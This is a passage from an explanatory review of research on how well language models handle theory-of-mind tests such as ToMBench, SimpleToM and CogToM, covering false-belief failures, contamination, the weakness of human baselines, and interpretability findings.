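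On the detection test, models can score near 50% overall for opposite reasons. GPT-4o accepted nearly every story, whether or not it contained an error. Gemini 3 Pro found most of the errors but also rejected 72% of the correct stories.

The human scores come from two people who answered 50 questions per test. This sample is enough to show that people did much better on next actions. On detection, the human score has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the 8-point gap between people and Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance.

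Larger size and longer reasoning helped little. Llama 3.1 scored 51% on next actions with 8 billion parameters and 55% with 70 billion, and GPT-5 scored 57% at low reasoning effort and 58% at high effort. Removing the answer options also didn't change the results much.

Telling the models to pay attention to what characters know made a larger difference, raising average accuracy by about 15 points on next actions and 13 on detection. The best next-action score rose to 85%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models don't understand how people's actions depend on what they know. A more cautious reading is that models can often work this out but don't unless the question prompts them to. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on an older test whose 40-word stories about where objects are make the relevant fact much more obvious.

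The gain on next actions could also be partly artificial. The correct answer is always what the character would do without knowing the hidden fact, and no matching stories have a character who knows it, so a model could improve just by always choosing the less informed action. The detection test includes correct stories, which makes its 13-point gain better evidence of real improvement.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

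Most of these questions require a model to work out what the character saw or heard, infer what the character therefore knows or believes, and use this to choose an answer. Two studies tried to find out which step fails.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested eight models on Sally-Anne-type stories from ToMi and conversations from FANToM. They first asked the models who had perceived each sentence. The models were right 78% of the time on ToMi and 93% on FANToM, and in most cases they did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief versions.

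The researchers then gave the models the correct list of who had perceived what and asked about the characters' beliefs. In another test, they removed everything the character had not perceived. The table compares results on the ToMi false-belief questions for the five models used in all the experiments.

| Model | Story only | With the list | Unseen events removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 72% | 99% |
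| GPT-4o | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80% | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60% | 61% | 97% |

Three of the five models did worse with the list, although it should have made the questions much easier. Removing the unseen events brought all five close to 100%, but it also left only one location for the object in the story, so the models no longer had to separate their own knowledge from the character's. The comparison shows that the models could usually tell who had seen what but had trouble ignoring what the character had missed. Jung and colleagues compare this to a weakness in inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information.

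Removing unseen events raised GPT-4o's all-or-nothing score on FANToM's false-belief conversations from under 1% with the list to 57%, but Mixtral's stayed at about 4%.

OmniToM (2026) suggests that models also struggle to work out who knows what when the story doesn't make it obvious. Bawatneh and colleagues gave nine models a list of beliefs from each story and asked them to label each belief in seven ways. One label, knowledge access, records who could know or share the belief. Accuracy on this label ranged from 56% to 75%, while the best models scored above 95% at recognising whether a belief was about the world or about another belief.

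The difference from the 2024 study probably comes from the stories. In ToMi and FANToM, being present is usually enough for a character to know what happened. OmniToM's stories come from ToMBench, where a character may learn something from a hint, a gesture or another person's remark. Also, OmniToM's labels come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some answers marked as errors may be reasonable.

In another test, eight of the nine models had to find the beliefs rather than label them, and GPT-5 judged their answers. The best F1 score, which penalises both missed beliefs and incorrect additions, was 57.7%, while the best overall labelling accuracy was 86%. These figures use different scales, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to find beliefs than to label them. But F1 scores fell sharply when models moved from facts about the world to characters' beliefs about it.

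The reasoning therefore fails at different points in different tests. Tara's story explicitly includes the fact that the robot has never known flying creatures, so a model that answers "eagle" has failed to use this fact. In the story about Mark, the model has to account for his being unable to see into the bushes and disregard the information about the injured person. In the table task, it has to work out the other person's view, which earlier steps usually supply in false-belief stories.

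### Which explanations fit the failures?

Word association fits the pretend-play results best, since it explains why models did worse than guessing. It may also contribute to the errors about Mark, because injuries are strongly associated with calling an ambulance. Researchers could test the pretend-play explanation by describing Tara's movements without mentioning birds. If models then chose the fish, the mention of birds must have misled them.

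Weak spatial reasoning is a more natural explanation for the low scores on the table task, because the calculation would be the same if Xiao Zhou were a camera. A version with a camera would show whether models fail at imagining someone's view or just at rotating a layout. CogToM has no such control, so its percept scores are poor evidence of a specifically social weakness.

Faulty answer keys probably explain some of the errors on the Synesthetic Fallacy task and on ToMBench's attention questions, where people agreed with the official answer only 65% of the time. CogToM's annotators agreed on every question of a nearly identical attention task, but they had studied the task's rules and examples. Faulty answer keys can't explain much of the models' failure on pretend play in Chinese or on next actions, where untrained people scored above 90%.

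None of these results covers GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. The pretend-play scores are the oldest and the most likely to be out of date. The next-action scores are more recent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69% on that task, well above chance, but every model scored more than 20 points below people.

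## How far can the scores be trusted?

A battery score is good evidence of how a model answers similar questions, but weaker evidence of how it handles altered stories or whether it uses what it can state about a character's mind. Memorised questions probably add little to overall scores, but they could greatly inflate scores on the hardest abilities. The human baseline for ToMBench is too small to show whether the newest models match people.

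### The dispute over altered stories

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved about 90% of a set of false-belief tasks. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training.

Within weeks, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside, and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn and should believe the bag contains popcorn despite the label, but GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate".

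Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). They found that models could solve some tasks but struggled with altered versions, and concluded that the models relied on shallow cues. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's unintended cues.

Kosinski made the test much stricter for the version published in 2024, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. Each of the 40 tasks now had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. The GPT-3.5 version that had solved about 90% under the old rules solved only 20%, so the early result depended heavily on the lack of controls.

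Ullman argues that clear failures should count for more than a high average. Someone who understands why Sam is wrong about the closed bag should not misjudge what she believes about the transparent one. A defender can reply that the model may not have connected "transparent" with being able to see inside, or may have taken the mention of a label as a hint that the label matters. One way to check is to ask the model whether Sam can see the popcorn. If it answers yes and still says she believes the bag contains chocolate, the error is in its reasoning about her belief.

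Sahin and colleagues point out that adults sometimes fail altered stories too, as Strachan and colleagues had found, so it is unsettled whether this weakness separates models from people. They also cite a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who used a program to generate stories with varied combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things. GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1-70B scored 0% on the stories that the program selected for difficulty. Because of that selection, the scores show that failures are easy to find but don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary stories.

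*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind to an unclear standard for judging them. Some researchers ask whether models behave as people do, while others ask whether they reach their answers by the same kind of computation. A score on a test battery directly measures only behaviour.

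The sceptics were right about GPT-3.5. Newer models do better on many altered stories, especially when they reason before answering, but most of the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed the transparent-container version.

### Contamination

Researchers have three main ways to check whether a test was in a model's training data. They can search the data, but only if the developer has published it. They can ask the model to reproduce or continue the test's questions. They can also compare the model's scores on published questions with its scores on new ones of the same kind.

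Chen, Wu and colleagues used the second method on the Sally-Anne story. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the test with its answer, and both nearly reproduced the original, including the marble, the basket and the box. This shows that the models' training data included the story or descriptions of it, but not that the models would fail on a story with other objects.

ToMBench's questions were new in 2024, so the ten models in the original study could not have memorised them. Memorisation is more likely for newer models, because the paper prints sample questions with the correct answers marked, the team planned to release the full set online, and CogToM and OmniToM reuse some of the material. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether newer models have memorised ToMBench.

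Testing whether a model has seen these stories would be fairly easy because the English version has unusual wording. The researchers told GPT-4 to translate everything into the present tense, so a grandmother asks "Do you water my flowers?" when she means "Did you". A model that continued one of these stories word for word would almost certainly have seen it. The present tense may also make some English questions harder, since many questions depend on the order of events.

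A simple calculation shows how much memorisation could matter. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and would answer a share *a* of the rest correctly. Its score is then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

GPT-5.5 scored 84.6% on ToMBench. If it had memorised a fifth of the answers, its accuracy on the rest would be (0.846 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 81%, so memorisation would have added less than 4 points. But if a model could only guess at the pretend-play questions, memorising a fifth of those answers would raise its score on them from 25% to 40%. So if a recent model does well on those questions, researchers should confirm the result with new stories.

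### Whole stories

When Chen, Wu and colleagues gave credit for a ToMBench story only if every question about it was answered correctly, the average score in Chinese fell from 85.4% to 71.8% for people and from 75.3% to 55.6% for GPT-4-1106, the best model. The gap between them grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points. The researchers take this as a sign that models do not understand social situations as fully as people do.

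Much of that growth is arithmetic. If someone answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all *k* questions about a story right is *p*^*k*. With two questions per story, accuracies of 85.4% and 75.3% become 72.9% and 56.7%, so the gap widens from 10.1 to 16.2 points without any change in understanding.

The next table applies this formula to each task, using the number of questions per story. The gaps are people's scores minus GPT-4-1106's, in percentage points.

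| Task | Questions per story | Gap by question | Gap by story | Gap expected from random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcome | 3 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| Scalar implicature | 2 | 27.5 | 38.0 | 34.0 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| False belief | 6 | −4.0 | 0.0 | −13.3 |
| Ambiguous stories | 2 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Hints | about 1 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Strange stories | about 2 | 13.0 | 22.4 | 21.5 |
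| Faux pas | 4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Mean | – | 10.1 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

Random mistakes alone would widen the gap to 14.0 points, which explains about 4 of the 6 points it grew. Most of the rest comes from the false-belief stories, where people's mistakes were concentrated in fewer stories. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 understood the stories less well than its ordinary score suggests.

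### Twenty students as a human baseline

The 20 graduate students in the ToMBench study divided its 2,860 questions among themselves. Each question seems to have received only one answer, because the published percentages match whole numbers of correct answers. For example, 78.6% on an ability with 42 questions is 33 correct answers, and 94.4% on one with 142 questions is 134. If the students shared the questions equally, each answered 143 for $15.

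The human baseline for an ability with 20 questions comes from about 20 answers. The students' 65% on knowledge–attention links is 13 correct answers out of 20, with a margin of error of about 21 points. If different students answered different questions about the same story, their whole-story score of 71.8% does not measure how often any one person understood a whole story.

The overall average is more precise, but it still depends on who took part. If students' accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 20 students would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 8/√20, or about 3.5 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1.5 points below the human average, which is within that margin, so the baseline would not show whether it is worse than people, as good or slightly better.

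The models and the students may also have worked under different conditions. The prompt told the models to pick an option at random if they thought the story did not contain enough information. A model that picked at random would lose points it could have earned with its best guess. However, most models had five attempts at each question, which may have helped them.

Human baselines in other studies range from two people, in Yang and colleagues' tests of what characters know, to 613, in Trott and colleagues' study. ToMBench's baseline would be better if several people answered each question and the results included the spread between them. This would also show which questions careful readers disagree on.

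### Stating what someone knows and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models apply what they can state about a character's mind. They used language models to generate 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept only the 1,147 that three human annotators approved in every respect. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. Three questions follow:

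- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

She cannot see inside the can, so she does not know about the mould. She will therefore pay, and paying is reasonable. Each question has two options, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
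|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character did not know the key fact, but it predicted the wrong action about a third of the time and misjudged the action more than half the time. The scores far below 50% suggest that models judged the action by what the reader knows.

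One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The question is whether the neighbour will offer to help or keep away and call animal control. Asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour would put safety first because the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, but its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

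Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped much more than step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-4o, the reminder raised accuracy on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 62.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement with the reminder, but Llama 3.1-405B scored only 25.8% on judgement even with the reminder. The models often had the relevant fact but did not use it unprompted, much as Yang and colleagues found with their next-action questions.

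SimpleToM has the same weakness as a false-belief test without controls. The character never knows the key fact, so the right answers are always "not aware", the uninformed action and "reasonable". A model that always answered "not aware" would score 100% on awareness. A model that called anything connected with harm unreasonable would do badly on judgement even if it tracked the character's knowledge perfectly. Controls would be easy to write, because the researchers also collected a likely action for a character who knows the fact.

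Even so, the gap between awareness and behaviour is a good reason not to treat a test-battery score as a measure of social skill. Many of the questions in ToMBench and CogToM are directly about a mental state, the kind that models in this study answered best. Chen, Wu and colleagues warn that understanding these principles does not guarantee that a model will apply them in conversation.

### Does GPT-4o use one consistent model of behaviour?

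Psychologists call theory of mind a "theory" because it links mental states to actions in a way that should work in both directions and in any setting. If you can predict what Jason will do from what he wants and believes, you should also be able to work out from his actions what he wants. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-4o has such a theory, even one that differs from a human's.

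In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what is in them, what Jason believes is in them and which fruit he likes. GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open. There are 9 combinations of contents, 9 combinations of beliefs and 3 possible preferences, which makes 243 cases.

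Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes and the basket contains something better. He dislikes one of the fruits in two-thirds of the cases. In a third of those cases, he thinks the box contains only that fruit. In two-thirds of the cases where he thinks this, he also thinks the basket contains something better. He should therefore cross in 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 15%, of all cases, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did more than always answer "box", since its predictions agreed best with a rule that combined beliefs, desires and effort.

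The second setting has the same structure but is about a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket. If GPT-4o used one general model, its predictions in the two settings should match almost perfectly, but their correlation was only 0.48.

The researchers also had GPT-4o infer mental states from actions. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two settings (0.78), but those about desires hardly matched (0.18). The researchers then checked its consistency within each setting. If GPT-4o explains Jason's walk to the basket by a certain belief and desire, it should predict the same walk when given that belief and desire. It did so less reliably than a consistent model would.

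Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences. Their evidence does not establish this, because the two could be related without agreeing almost perfectly. The two settings may also be less equivalent than they look. Waiting 85 minutes may seem much more burdensome than walking 50 steps, and without human participants we cannot tell how closely people's answers would match. The study also covers only one model, released in May 2024. It is still a useful warning, because GPT-4o gave sensible answers in the first setting, and a battery of such cases would not have revealed the inconsistency.

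### Battery scores and dialogue

If theory-of-mind tests measure something useful, models that score higher should do better in conversations that depend on what the other person knows. In a Japanese study, Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmark scores are related to dialogue ability by comparing seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B, on three theory-of-mind tests and six dialogue tasks.

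The tasks included Taboo, a word-guessing game, and MutualFriends, in which two players with different lists of friends must find the one friend on both lists. Each model talked with a copy of itself or with a simple program. The table shows how strongly the models' test scores correlated with their average dialogue scores.

| Questions | HiToM | FANToM | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
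| Where things really are | 0.84 | – | – |
| First-order beliefs | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Second-order beliefs | −0.08 | 0.75 | −0.02 |

With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and ToMBench's overall correlation does not. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.94, which is compatible with either no relationship or a very close one. For FANToM, the interval is about 0.27 to 0.98. FANToM consists of conversations, which may be why it predicts dialogue better than the two tests based on stories.

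HiToM's questions about where an object really is require no theory of mind, yet they predicted dialogue scores as well as its questions about beliefs did. This supports a simpler explanation than theory of mind, which is that stronger models may just be better at both reading stories and playing word games. Iseno and colleagues suggest that developers could improve dialogue by concentrating on first-order beliefs in conversations, but to show that theory of mind adds something, researchers would need many more models and a separate measure of general ability to control for.

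Second-order beliefs may still matter in conversation, despite the near-zero correlations. These games may rarely require them, and the HiToM questions allow shortcuts that would not help in a real exchange.

### What produces a correct answer?

Behaviour alone cannot show how a model reaches its answer, so Sahin and colleagues examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B and, for some analyses, Google's Gemma 2 27B. In November 2026 they reported that the models solve simple false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting that a stored version of something is out of date.

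The researchers built matching problems about beliefs, photographs and computer code:

| Type | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck. |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it. | Someone photographs it after Bob has moved it. |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy, so `b` keeps its old value when an item in `a` changes. | `b = a` makes both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. |

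They then took the output of one attention head while the model read one version and inserted it while the model read another. If the answer shifted, that head carried relevant information. Repeating this for all 1,920 heads in Qwen showed two largely separate groups. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mainly signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, while those in layers 36 to 46 mainly retrieved the answer.

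The pattern of effects for outdated beliefs correlated strongly with the patterns for outdated code (0.87) and outdated photographs (0.76). The researchers also extracted the signal from the photograph problems and added it to 22 heads while the model read stories about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other location about as strongly as a signal taken from the belief stories. The signal from the code problems had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On photograph problems, for example, the code signal had 23% of the effect of the photograph signal.

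This counts against pure memorisation, but it also means that a good false-belief score may largely reflect the ability to track old and new versions of things.

Whether that counts against theory of mind depends on the standard used. Psychologists designed the photograph task to test whether children find false beliefs especially difficult. In adults, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many researchers take as evidence of specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the models, but they do not claim to have ruled it out. Their stories followed only three templates, had two possible answers and concerned only first-order beliefs. The finding does not cover how models judge desires, emotions or sarcasm, where there may be no outdated version to detect.

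### Do models reverse the order of child development?

Tong and colleagues claim that many models show a "developmental inversion", doing well on skills that children acquire late and badly on those they acquire early. They ordered six CogToM tasks by the age at which children typically master them, from the Yummy-yucky task (earliest) to hidden emotions (latest). In that order, Qwen-7B scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%. GPT-5.1's scores did not rise in the same way, but it did much worse on the See-Know task than on hidden emotions.

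They relate this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people consider difficult, such as playing chess, are often easier for machines than tasks that come naturally to a small child, such as recognising objects. This explanation works only if the written tasks measure the same skills as the originals, which is doubtful.

In the original Yummy-yucky experiment, a researcher tasted two foods in front of a toddler, showed disgust at one and pleasure at the other, and then held out her hand for more. The child only had to give her some food. CogToM's version requires the model to imagine being a character with given tastes, read descriptions of someone else's reactions and choose among four written options. An 18-month-old could not attempt this, so we can't judge how hard the written version is from the age at which children pass the original.

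The See-Know task has changed even more. The classic version tests whether the reader understands that someone who has looked inside a container knows what it holds and someone who hasn't looked doesn't. CogToM's story about buried treasure instead requires the reader to keep track of several people at once. GPT-5.1's score of 62% may therefore reflect the harder story more than the lack of a skill that develops early.

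Putting hidden-emotion tests in writing may have made them easier. In one CogToM story, a teacher reads out the mistakes in Yifan's essay and the class laughs. Yifan "squeezed out a smile" and joins in. The options for his true feeling are happy, nervous, sad and excited. The text describes the smile as forced, a description that a child looking at a real face doesn't get. A model can find the answer, "sad", by considering how people usually feel when others laugh at them.

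Results from another test, CoMMET, also contradict a general reversal. Llama 3.2 11B did best on desires, followed by emotions, beliefs and second-order stories, which is close to the order in which children acquire these skills. The order of a model's scores evidently depends on how researchers write the questions.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that turning visual tasks into text makes them less like the original assessments. Their results do show that models can fail questions that human annotators find obvious, most clearly on the Yummy-yucky task. To test for a developmental reversal, researchers could read the CogToM stories aloud to children of different ages and see which ones the children master first. The researchers could then give the same stories to successive training checkpoints of one model, since scores from finished models do not show the order in which the skills appeared.
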